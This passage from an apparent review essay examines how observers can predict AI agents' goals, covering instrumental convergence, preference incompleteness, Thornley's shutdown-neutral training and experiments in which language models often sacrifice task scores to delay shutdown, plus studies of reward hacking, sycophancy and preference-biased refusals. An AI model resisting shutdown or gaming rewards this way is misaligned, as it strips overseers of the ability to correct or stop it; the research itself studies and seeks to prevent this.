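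A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. This seems right for any agent that judges the future by its present goal. An agent that judged each moment by whatever goal it would have then might gladly adopt a very easy one. To predict whether an agent will protect its goal, an observer therefore needs to know both that it is rational and how it evaluates the future.

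Southan says in the same discussion that preserving a goal is usually rational but not required, and that the argument isn't a prediction of what any agent will do. The argument is therefore compatible with agents having a strong tendency to preserve their goals.

### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that whether this is true depends on what "promote" means, and that neither of the main kinds of account of promotion supports the premise. One kind explains promotion in terms of probability, and the other in terms of how well an action fits a goal.

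If promoting a goal means making success more likely, gathering resources does not always promote it. With a full battery, the courier is already certain to reach the office, so owning a power station would not improve its chances. Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would just delay it. The best reply is that Bostrom had more open-ended goals in mind, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, where more computers would always help. But an observer who relies on this reply has to know that the goal is open-ended, and so already knows something about it.

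If an action promotes a goal, the agent has a reason to do it but may have stronger reasons not to.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is unknown

Suppose someone finds the courier parked beside a charger in a strange town and doesn't know what it is for. If it is competent and cares only about results, they can expect it to charge its battery while it has nothing else to do, because it can do anything with a full battery that it could do with an empty one. They can also expect it to use a free traffic report and to keep out of the canal. They can't predict whether it would deliver a parcel late to recharge, since that depends on what it wants and how much.

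The downsides of seeking power matter less when an agent could gain control over almost everything. Tarsney argues that most agents would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt had very large downsides. He thinks convergence may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where no agent can gain that much control and trying is dangerous.

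Observers of learned agents also rarely have to treat every goal as equally likely. Gallow concedes that training an agent for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, though he sets this aside for the sake of argument. Brown and Young predicted maze agents' preferences from their training, which they could not have done if the agents' desires were random. The stranger would be helped just by learning that the robot expects to make deliveries for years, because the robot would then have a reason to recharge even if that made a parcel late.

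## When goals conflict

When the battery is low, delivering first earns the courier 10 and recharging first earns it 4 + *w*, so it delivers first if *w* is below 6. An observer who knows only that the courier wants to deliver and to recharge has no reason to expect one action over the other.

Arguments that AI agents will try to stay switched on can have the same gap. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these arguments need assumptions about which goals an agent has and how much each one counts.

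### Weights and priorities

The simplest assumption is that the trade-off weights are fixed. If *w* is 12, the courier recharges first whenever delivering first has more than a 50% chance of running the battery down. That one value is then enough to predict the courier's choice in every conflict of this kind, including ones nobody has observed.

Alternatively, one goal may have strict priority, so that the other matters only when the options are equally good for the first. If the battery has priority, the courier recharges first however small the risk of running out. If delivery has priority, it delivers on time even when the battery is certain to run out. No finite *w* gives the battery strict priority. Even with *w* at 6 million, the courier would deliver first if the risk were below one in a million.

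The weights may also change with context. Thorstad describes asking his dog to drop something disgusting it has picked up. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. To predict what the dog will do, an observer has to know both what it wants and whether anyone has told it to stop. Similarly, the courier's *w* might be 12 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon.

| How the courier weighs its goals | 1% risk to the battery | 60% risk, morning | 60% risk, afternoon |
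|---|---|---|---|
| *w* is always 12 | Delivers first | Recharges first | Recharges first |
| The battery has strict priority | Recharges first | Recharges first | Recharges first |
| Delivery has strict priority | Delivers first | Delivers first | Delivers first |
| *w* is 12 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon | Delivers first | Recharges first | Delivers first |

An observer who has seen the courier recharge on many risky mornings can rule out only the possibility that delivery always takes priority. The other three possibilities lead to different predictions for low-risk days or for afternoons.

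Strict priority for the battery is also hard to reconcile with what the courier does on ordinary days. Almost every trip carries some small risk of running out of power, so a courier that always put its battery first would hardly ever leave the charger.

Weights that change with the context are more plausible for learned agents, since the maze-solving mouse seemed to pursue different goals in different mazes. But the observer has to decide in advance which features of the situation matter, because otherwise the weights can be adjusted to fit any choice. The observer also needs to see goals conflict in each kind of context to estimate the weights there.

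### Close conflicts

Even an observer who knows the weights exactly may be unable to predict what an agent will do when its goals are closely balanced. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, a courier with *w* = 2 has a utility gap of 4 in favour of delivering first, and does so 98% of the time. With *w* = 5.5, the gap is 0.5 and the courier delivers first 62% of the time. An observer who always predicts "deliver" will be wrong on 38% of low-battery days, and knowing more about the courier's goals will not reduce that error.

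Errors in the weights also matter more when a conflict is close. If the observer knows only that *w* is between 1 and 3, the chance of delivering first is between 95% and 99%. If *w* is between 5 and 7, an equally wide range, the chance is between 27% and 73%.

A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, but this only helps an observer who knows the weights precisely. With β = 10, the courier delivers first 99% of the time if *w* is 5.5, but less than 1% of the time if *w* is 6.5. An observer whose estimate of *w* is off by 1 could therefore predict the wrong action almost every day.

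### Equal options and unranked options

A courier that delivers first on half of its low-battery days may be indifferent between the two options, with *w* at exactly 6, or it may have incomplete preferences and not rank them at all. One way to represent incomplete preferences is to give *w* a range and say that the courier prefers an option only if it is better for every value in that range. If *w* ranges from 4 to 8, recharging first is worth between 8 and 12 and delivering first is worth 10, so neither option is better for every value of *w*.

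The small-improvement test is meant to distinguish the two cases. The observer makes one option slightly better and checks whether this decides the choice. Suppose the courier can take a second small parcel to the same office, which makes delivering first worth 11. An indifferent courier would now always deliver first. The courier with a range might still do either, because 11 is between 8 and 12. It would always deliver first only if the improvement were worth more than 2.

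The courier's mistakes can make this test misleading. If *w* is 6 and β is 1, the extra parcel raises the chance of delivering first from 50% to only 73%. An observer who sees the courier still recharge first on some days might wrongly conclude that its preferences are incomplete.

Comparing three options in pairs is more informative than comparing only two. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. If the random choices are evenly split, the noisy-choice model can't explain this pattern. It would have to assign pistachio and plain mint equal utilities, so the person would have to choose mint with chocolate chips over pistachio every time, as they do over plain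 mint.

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) proposes a criterion for distinguishing indifference from indecisiveness, based on choices from larger menus. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) explains how it works for an agent that accepts every option that nothing else on the menu beats. If such an agent is indifferent between pistachio and mint, it will accept both or reject both whenever both are on the menu. The ice cream customer accepts either when they are the only flavours. When mint with chocolate chips is added, she rejects plain mint but still accepts pistachio, so she can't be indifferent between pistachio and plain mint.

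The criterion is better at ruling out indifference than at establishing it. Gerasimou points out that if an agent always accepts or rejects two options together, its choices fit equally well with being unable to rank them. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, similarly concludes that one-shot choices can't separate indifference from incompleteness, but sequences of trades can. An agent that swaps only between options it considers equally good never ends up worse off. The ice cream customer, however, might swap her mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and then the pistachio for plain mint. She had no preference against either trade, but she now has a flavour she likes less than the one she started with.

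The distinction matters to someone who wants to change the courier's behaviour with a small incentive. It doesn't help predict what the courier will do on a single low-battery day, because either kind of courier might do either thing.

### An experiment with gift cards

Gerasimou looked for both kinds of preference in an experiment with 282 people at the University of St Andrews. There were six options, each a pair of £10 gift cards. Each person saw 50 menus of two, three or four options and could select more than one from each menu. Half of the participants had to select at least one option, while the rest could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

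At the end, each participant received a pair of gift cards from one randomly picked menu. People who kept to an earlier selection also received £2.40. Those who had put off choosing received £2.10, and those who switched to something they had not selected received £1.20. Anyone who had selected the whole menu received a random pair and £2.40, so people with a favourite had a reason not to select everything.

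Gerasimou compared each person's 50 decisions with three models, and counted a model as a good fit if no more than about five decisions departed from it. Utility maximisation allows people to be indifferent between options but assumes they can compare any two. The other two models allow incomplete preferences. In one, people accept every option that nothing else on the menu beats. In the other, they choose only when some option is at least as good as all the rest, and otherwise put off choosing. He excluded nine people who always selected everything or never chose.

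| Best-fitting model | Had to choose (138 people) | Could put off choosing (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 61 | 30 |
| Accepts every unbeaten option | 16 | 7 |
| Chooses only if one option is at least as good as the rest | 0 | 37 |
| No good fit | 61 | 61 |

These fits are very unlikely to be due to luck, since no simulated person choosing at random came within 13 decisions of any model. Among the real people with a good fit, about four in five appeared to be indifferent between some options. Of the 37 who fitted the model with postponed choices, 30 had both indifference and unranked options. Forcing people to choose may also make their preferences look more complete than they are, because utility maximisation fitted twice as many people in the group that had to choose.

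The models were less successful at describing people consistently over time. Gerasimou split each person's decisions into two halves and fitted the models again. The same model fitted best in both halves and overall for 50 of the 77 people with a good fit in the group that had to choose, but for only 15 of 74 in the group that could put off choosing. Another 17 of those 74 went from incomplete preferences in the first half to utility maximisation in the second, perhaps because they had worked out what they liked. Anyone who inferred incomplete preferences from these people's early choices would have predicted their later ones poorly.

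### What random choices reveal

An agent that makes different choices in identical situations may be indifferent, indecisive, or trying out options it likes less. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, give a test for each explanation. Their tests for indifference and indecisiveness depend only on which options an agent sometimes chooses, not on how often it chooses them.

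Suppose an agent always chooses *y* over *z*, but splits its choices evenly between *x* and *y* and between *x* and *z*. Indecisiveness can explain this pattern, as in the ice cream example. Indifference can't, because *x* would have to be exactly as good as both *y* and *z*, even though *y* is better than *z*.

Passing a test proves much less than failing one. An agent that chooses *x* over *y* 99% of the time, and always chooses either over *z*, passes the test for indifference, but Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that the agent prefers *x* and occasionally makes a mistake. Any agent with some chance of choosing each option also passes, and this includes every agent that follows the noisy-choice model. The courier with a *w* of 2 would pass even though it delivers first 98% of the time.

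The test for experimentation does use the frequencies, requiring that the agent choose its favourites most often and never choose a worse option more often than a better one. A noisy-choice agent also passes this test, so the test can't distinguish experimentation from mistakes. The difference matters for prediction if the agent can learn, because an agent that is experimenting may stop once it has found out what the other options are like, whereas one that makes random errors will probably continue.

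### Whether a rational agent must rank everything

Economists often include completeness in their definition of rationality. If they are right to do so, an observer could expect a sufficiently rational AI agent to have a definite ranking for every conflict, even if the ranking was hard to discover. The main argument for this conclusion is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have had for free:

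1. An agent has no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers the chocolate chips to plain mint.
2. It starts with the chocolate chips and accepts a swap for pistachio, since it has no preference against this.
3. It accepts a swap of the pistachio for plain mint for the same reason.
4. It then pays a small amount to get the chocolate chips back.
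5. An agent that foresaw this would complete its preferences in advance to avoid the loss.

The agent's preferences don't require it to accept both swaps, so the argument shows only that it might end up worse off. Thornley adds that the agent can protect itself without completing its preferences by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. After trading mint chocolate chip for pistachio, the agent would refuse to trade the pistachio for plain mint.

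Some philosophers reply that resolute choice is irrational, because an agent's preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened in the past. Thornley answers that this hardly matters to someone designing an AI agent. The designer only needs an agent that can make a plan and keep to it, which is clearly possible.

His answer refutes the claim that capable agents must end up with complete preferences, but it doesn't make them easier to predict. To predict whether a resolute agent holding pistachio will accept plain mint, an observer has to know whether it previously had the chocolate chips.

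### Training an agent to lack preferences

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown. He proposes training an agent to have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. In his terms, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent that wants to make paperclips would choose the future with the most paperclips from those in which it shuts down at noon, and would do the same for those in which it shuts down at midnight. But it would choose at random between shutting down at noon and shutting down at midnight.

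If the agent were trained to be indifferent between being switched off at noon and at midnight, that indifference would be too fragile. One extra paperclip by midnight would make it prefer to keep running, and it might then resist being switched off at noon. With the preferences Thornley proposes, no number of extra paperclips would make it prefer to keep running.

An agent can often change only the odds of an early shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences acts as if it couldn't affect those odds. One test of the idea asks a language model to summarise a legal case. The model has a 65% chance of shutting down early, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late, with one that scores 9. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75% by spending time on a script, but its summary will then score 1 if the shutdown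 is early and 7 if it is late. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises its average score will write it. A model of the kind Thornley wants will not, because the script lowers the score by 2 whether the shutdown comes early or late.

An observer who knew that an agent had such preferences could predict that it wouldn't sacrifice other goals to avoid shutdown, even without knowing what those goals were. Suppose the courier had these preferences and treated an empty battery as a shutdown. Suppose also that the battery might or might not last, whether the courier recharged first or delivered first. Recharging first would make today's parcel late even if the battery lasted, and would only improve the odds of lasting longer. The courier would therefore deliver first, and the observer could predict this without knowing *w*. But the observer couldn't predict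 how long the agent would choose to run when it could choose without giving anything up, because it would choose at random.

Ordinary training often produces an agent that always takes the same action in the same situation. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, instead had agents repeat the same task several times without remembering their earlier attempts. The reward for each attempt was

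$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

where *c* is the agent's score, *m* is the best possible score for the length of time it chose to run, *i* is the number of the attempt, *a* is how many earlier attempts had that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that repeats its first choice on the second attempt has its reward multiplied by about 0.95. One that switches has it multiplied by about 1.05. The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't remember what it chose before. Its best policy is to toss a coin and then do the task as well as possible in the time it has chosen.

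The first language-model results, from April 2026, were partly an effect of the order of the options. The October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* describes new experiments with four models, in which the order was random and the models reasoned before answering. The researchers scored neutrality from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing each length equally often). On new tasks, models with ordinary training scored 0.02 to 0.06, and models trained with the new reward scored 0.65 to 0.88. Nearly all of the randomness in the models' choices remained when the researchers kept the options in the same order. The models also almost always chose the better work for whichever length they picked.

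The researchers then gave the models choices like the one with the script, which differed from anything in training. The table shows how often models gave something up to make a late shutdown more likely. In the small-gain test, doing so raised the average score by no more than 0.6.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, new reward | Small-gain test, ordinary training | Small-gain test, new reward |
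|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The new reward clearly changed the models' behaviour, but all four still paid in most cases on the main test. Anyone who used Thornley's theorem to predict that they would refuse to pay would usually have been wrong. The theorem applies to agents that fully have the preferences, and these models had only partly learned them.

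General randomness probably doesn't explain the change. It would move the models' choices towards 50%, but Qwen3-14B went past 50% on the small-gain test, from 71% to 45%. When offered changes to the shutdown odds that improved the score for one or both shutdown times and lowered it for neither, the models with the new reward still accepted at least 94% of the time.

The models made all these choices in answer to hypothetical text questions, so it is still unknown how they would act as agents with real control over their own shutdown. An agent with the preferences Thornley wants might also create other agents that lack them. A reply in the discussion of the update concedes that the preferences don't rule this out if it would help the agent no matter when it was shut down.

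Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make AI agents perform considerably worse. The good usefulness scores in these experiments aren't evidence against this, because they measure how well a model did for the length of time it chose to run, not how much it achieved overall. In the legal example, an agent that chooses the answer counted as correct gives up 0.4 points on average. Similarly, a courier that ignored the risk of an empty battery would deliver today's parcel on time but might have no power to deliver tomorrow's.

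## Whether language models' measured preferences predict what they do

To estimate the courier's *w*, its owner has to wait for occasions when the battery is low. With a language model, researchers can instead describe two outcomes, ask which it prefers, and repeat this for thousands of pairs in an afternoon. *Utility Engineering* used such answers to assign each outcome a utility. If those utilities also predict what a model does when it isn't being asked about its preferences, an observer could use them to predict how it will settle conflicts between its goals.

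The usual distinction is between what an agent says it prefers (stated preferences) and what its choices imply it prefers (revealed preferences). Language models' answers to preference questions don't clearly belong to either category, because a model that picks $10,000 over a car has made a choice but receives neither and gives up nothing by answering.

### Fitting utilities to choices

To allow for answers that vary from one occasion to the next, *Utility Engineering* used a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². On each occasion, the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher number. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is

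$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below *z*. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks *x* 84% of the time. A program adjusts the means and variances until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, and the means then give a ranking.

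Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied this method to seven language models. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. A single ranking therefore describes these choices well. Earlier studies of this kind also found preferences that developers presumably didn't intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

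However, every test question had the same form as the questions used for fitting, and utilities that fit one kind of question may not fit another. Suppose two flights each cost $300, and a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for the first and $350 for the second. The second flight should then need a $50 discount to be equally attractive. If the model's direct estimate of the discount is $80, no single set of values fits all three estimates.

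Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran this check on six models with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Depending on the model, the two ways of measuring a difference in value disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%. The models were judging what a user described in the prompt would pay, so the result isn't direct evidence about their own preferences. But it shows that a model can be fairly consistent about which option is better and inconsistent about how much better. To predict what an agent will give up for a goal, an observer needs to know both which options it prefers and by how much.

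### Advice and refusals

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured the preferences of five leading models over 72 possible recipients of donations. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times, and separately ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two methods gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

In new conversations, a user asked each model which of two recipients should get a donation. The models' advice closely matched their measured preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

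These are the strongest positive results, but the behaviour being predicted is very similar to the measurement. A model that has no other information about the user may treat "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" as nearly the same question. The prompt for the two-way choice also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues think may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. Predicting the advice is still useful, because a user who asks for it probably doesn't know that the model has a ranking.

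Refusing to answer is less like stating a preference. Slama and colleagues counted how many times they had to repeat a donation question before a model gave a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. For the most preferred quarter of recipients, three of the models almost always explained refusals by saying the decision was personal. For the least preferred quarter, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time and often cited a need to stay neutral instead.

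### Working for a preferred reward

We might expect a model that wants some outcome to work harder when good work would bring that outcome about. Slama and colleagues told the models that a user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named recipient. The models then answered yes-or-no questions about short passages.

Two models were very slightly more accurate when answering for recipients they ranked highly. One of them answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. A third model showed a weak effect in the opposite direction, and the other two showed none.

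Slama and colleagues also gave the models computer security challenges and research questions that required tools. No model did significantly better for its five favourite recipients than for its five least favourite. They warn that these tests were too small to detect a slight effect, so there could still be one as small as the effect on the reading questions.

A preference between two charities is relevant to who should get a donation, but not to whether a passage supports "yes" or "no", so it gives a model that always tries to answer correctly no reason to change its answer. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences in such tasks. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that affect little beyond what a model says about a charity. Which explanation is right matters for prediction, because overridden preferences could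 still affect what a model does in a task that doesn't involve helping anyone.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the outcome a model is promised affects its writing, where quality can vary more than on a yes-or-no question. Their models wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese text into English. They told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models that couldn't see the promised outcome then judged which piece of work was better.

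Across 8,400 pairs, work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the seven models reliably did better for a preferred outcome on any of the four tasks. Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects. The table shows how often the work written under the first condition won.

| Conditions compared | Essays | Grant summaries | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
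|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard or no such instruction | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The texts show the same contrast. An instruction to try hard made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome made them less than two words longer.

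### Whether the rewards were too artificial

No sponsor was going to fund anything, and a model may have treated the promise as part of a writing exercise. If so, the experiment shows only that imaginary rewards don't motivate models. Zhou and Ackerman's best evidence against this is that the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. The models therefore didn't just ignore what the prompt said about the outcome. But safety training may make a model react to any mention of serious harm, whether or not it thinks the harm could happen, so this result doesn't prove that the models believed in the rewards.

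The rewards may also have been too similar. Even a less preferred outcome was often good, such as saving some animals, and an agent that wanted both outcomes would do its best for either. To check this, Zhou and Ackerman compared outcomes from across the whole range of utilities against a prompt that promised nothing. The quality of the work didn't rise with the utility of the outcome, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve it. A larger gap in utility between two outcomes also didn't make the preferred one more likely to produce the better work.

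The models could have written better, so the result can't be explained by their already doing their best. When told to try hard, they produced work that easily beat work from an ordinary prompt, but their work for a preferred outcome won only 48.6% of comparisons with work from that same prompt. Letting them reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

These controls make it hard to describe the models as maximising their fitted utilities. A utility maximiser would do better work if it could, provided that this raised the chance of an outcome it ranked highly and had no obvious downside. The models in this experiment chose a favoured outcome when it was one of two options, but they didn't write better to make it more likely.

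Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems right for the risk that a model will secretly put less effort into work whose results it dislikes, at least for the models they tested, which didn't include the most advanced ones. Their conclusion is less convincing for other risks. A model that ranks some groups of people below others could give biased advice without any special effort, as the donation results suggest. Writing quality is also only an indirect sign of what a model would do to bring about an outcome. Experiments in which an agent's assigned goal conflicts with avoiding harm test its actions more directly.

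### From preference tests to games

A model may seem generous in a test where generosity costs it little, then act selfishly when goals compete. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared the two situations. They gave three models 15 tests, most of them adapted from experiments with people, in which the model divided money or chose between money and environmental benefits. The models also played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt described:

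- In the public goods game, contributing a token costs the player money but raises the two players' total earnings.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if their joint contributions are too small.
- In the common-pool game, the players draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

All the outcomes could be described by a single utility function:

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}\,|X - Y| + \theta_{env}\,E$$

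*X* is the model's own money, *Y* is its partner's, and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weight θ_a measures altruism, from 0 if only the model's own money matters to it to 1 if only its partner's does. The other weights measure the importance of money, inequality and the environment to the model.

Suppose a contributed token returns 0.4 to the model and 0.8 to its partner, with no effect on the environment, and the model gives no weight to inequality. If θ_a is 0.5, a contributed token is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and a kept token is worth 0.5, so the model should contribute. If θ_a is 0, a contributed token is worth 0.4 and a kept token is worth 1, so the model should keep everything.

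In the tests, all three models gave their partner's money roughly as much weight as their own, but in every game their estimated altruism was close to zero. They also seemed to give the environment much less weight in the games than in the tests. Predictions based on the tests underestimated how much money the models would earn for themselves. Poor planning can't fully explain this gap, because it also appeared in the final round, when there was no later round to plan for.

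Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. Abels and colleagues gave the models personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They fitted the utility function to a persona's choices in one game, along with settings for mistakes, short-sightedness and a tendency to repeat earlier moves. Without refitting, the result usually predicted choices in another game at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its persona's instructions perfectly. For money and the environment, the weights estimated from one game were also generally closer to those estimated from another than the weights from the tests were.

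The fitted weights can still differ between games, so they aren't fixed features of a model. A persona told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The games were also similar, each offering a choice of 0 to 10 tokens and a partner who followed a known rule. Abels and colleagues transferred the settings for mistakes and habits along with the preferences, so the successful predictions don't show how much the preferences contributed on their own.

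### Inferring costs from uncertain choices

When an agent doesn't know what its choice will lead to, an observer needs to know its beliefs to infer its preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models medical cases and asked them separately for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Yamin and colleagues then used the noisy-choice model to infer how much weight each language model gave to avoiding a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral.

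Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of disease. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing the disease and 1.2 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. If the penalty for deferring is 0.9, it should diagnose the disease. An observer can infer little about these penalties from one decision, but can narrow them down using decisions at many different probabilities.

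The inferred costs explained between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what costs they would use, and those answers explained only 24% to 58%. Asking again about specific cases helped for some models but not others. For Llama-4 Scout, the case-specific answers explained 60% of decisions, compared with 61% for the inferred costs.

This comparison favours the inferred costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions being explained. Some models also deferred almost every time in some medical areas, so an observer could predict those decisions from the habit alone. The experiments that changed the instructions are a better test of forecasting. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, predictions based on the original inferred costs correlated moderately (0.56) with how much the decisions improved. When they instead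 gave the models the correct probability of disease, the corresponding predictions failed (a correlation of −0.26).

This is probably because stating a probability changed the models' preferences as well as their beliefs. Once a prompt included an explicit number, the models acted as if deferring had become less desirable. A prediction that assumes preferences stay fixed while beliefs change can fail even when the estimates of both were reasonable.

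### Asking models what they would do

Instead of measuring utilities, an observer could also ask a model how it would behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such predictions on nine evaluations of problems such as reward hacking, lying under pressure and giving in to users. They used nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. They then checked whether various predictions identified the subjects where this happened most. The table shows average correlations across all nine evaluations.

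| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, from a similar description | 0.16 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
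| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| The model's behaviour in newly written scenarios of the same kind | 0.14 |
| Other models' average behaviour on the same test | 0.53 |

Models predicted behaviour better when they saw the exact questions, but no better when asked about themselves. They seem to predict their own behaviour from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign that larger models differed in this. Similarly, Babu and colleagues found that readers didn't predict a model's choices any better after reading its self-description. Asking models about "you" also biased their answers in their own favour. When given only a description, they put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general.

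The best predictor in the table doesn't require attributing goals to the model or asking it questions. It works when models find the same situations difficult or tempting, but it can fail when they don't. On one test of whether agents break the policies they are given, its correlation was −0.09.

The newly written scenarios described the same kind of behaviour as the evaluation, but what a model did in them only weakly predicted what it did in the evaluation. This is a reason not to assume that one test predicts another just because the two are broadly similar.

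In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) got better results by asking about a specific action. They gave 11 models two questionnaires and then four behavioural tasks, varying the settings and prompts for each model. One questionnaire measured broad personality traits, such as whether the model describes itself as cautious. The other measured its stated intentions for the coming task, such as whether it would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game.

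When the task followed in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour with an average correlation of 0.25, and the broad traits barely predicted it. The average was lowered by a test of implicit bias, in which models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. Without that test, it was 0.40. Correlations on the other three tests ranged from 0.22 for the gambling game to 0.67 for honesty.

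The shared conversation probably accounts for some of this success, since a model that can see its earlier answers may act consistently with them. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the answers still predicted implicit bias and honesty but not sycophancy, the tendency to agree with other people's opinions. The models' sycophantic behaviour wasn't consistent from one conversation to the next, so a questionnaire in one conversation could hardly have predicted it in another.

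### When models may decline to choose

Most of the rankings in these studies come from questions that require a choice, so a model with no definite preference will still appear to have one. Slama and colleagues used prompts that made refusals less likely so that they could compare every pair of recipients.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answers models are allowed to give can greatly affect how well their stated preferences match their choices. In the study, 24 models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where these values conflicted. When the models had to choose every time, the match between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. It improved considerably when the researchers let the models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing values and left those answers out of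 the ranking, while still forcing a choice in the dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below. This is only weak evidence that their values are unrelated to their choices, because some models gave one of these neutral answers in almost every dilemma, so their rankings depended on the few choices that were left. "Equal" suggests that a model is indifferent, while "depends" suggests that a predictor has to find out which features of the situation change the model's priorities.

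Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. A few models then followed their ranking more closely, but many followed it less closely, including all the Claude models they tested.

The right test format depends on what the agent will be able to do in the situation an observer wants to predict. A courier with a low battery can't answer "it depends", because even staying put will make the parcel late. A forced choice is therefore a reasonable test of what it will do. A language model that advises users can often ask for more information or decline to answer, and a test that rules out those responses can't measure how often it will give them.

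## How language-model agents act when an assigned goal conflicts with avoiding harm

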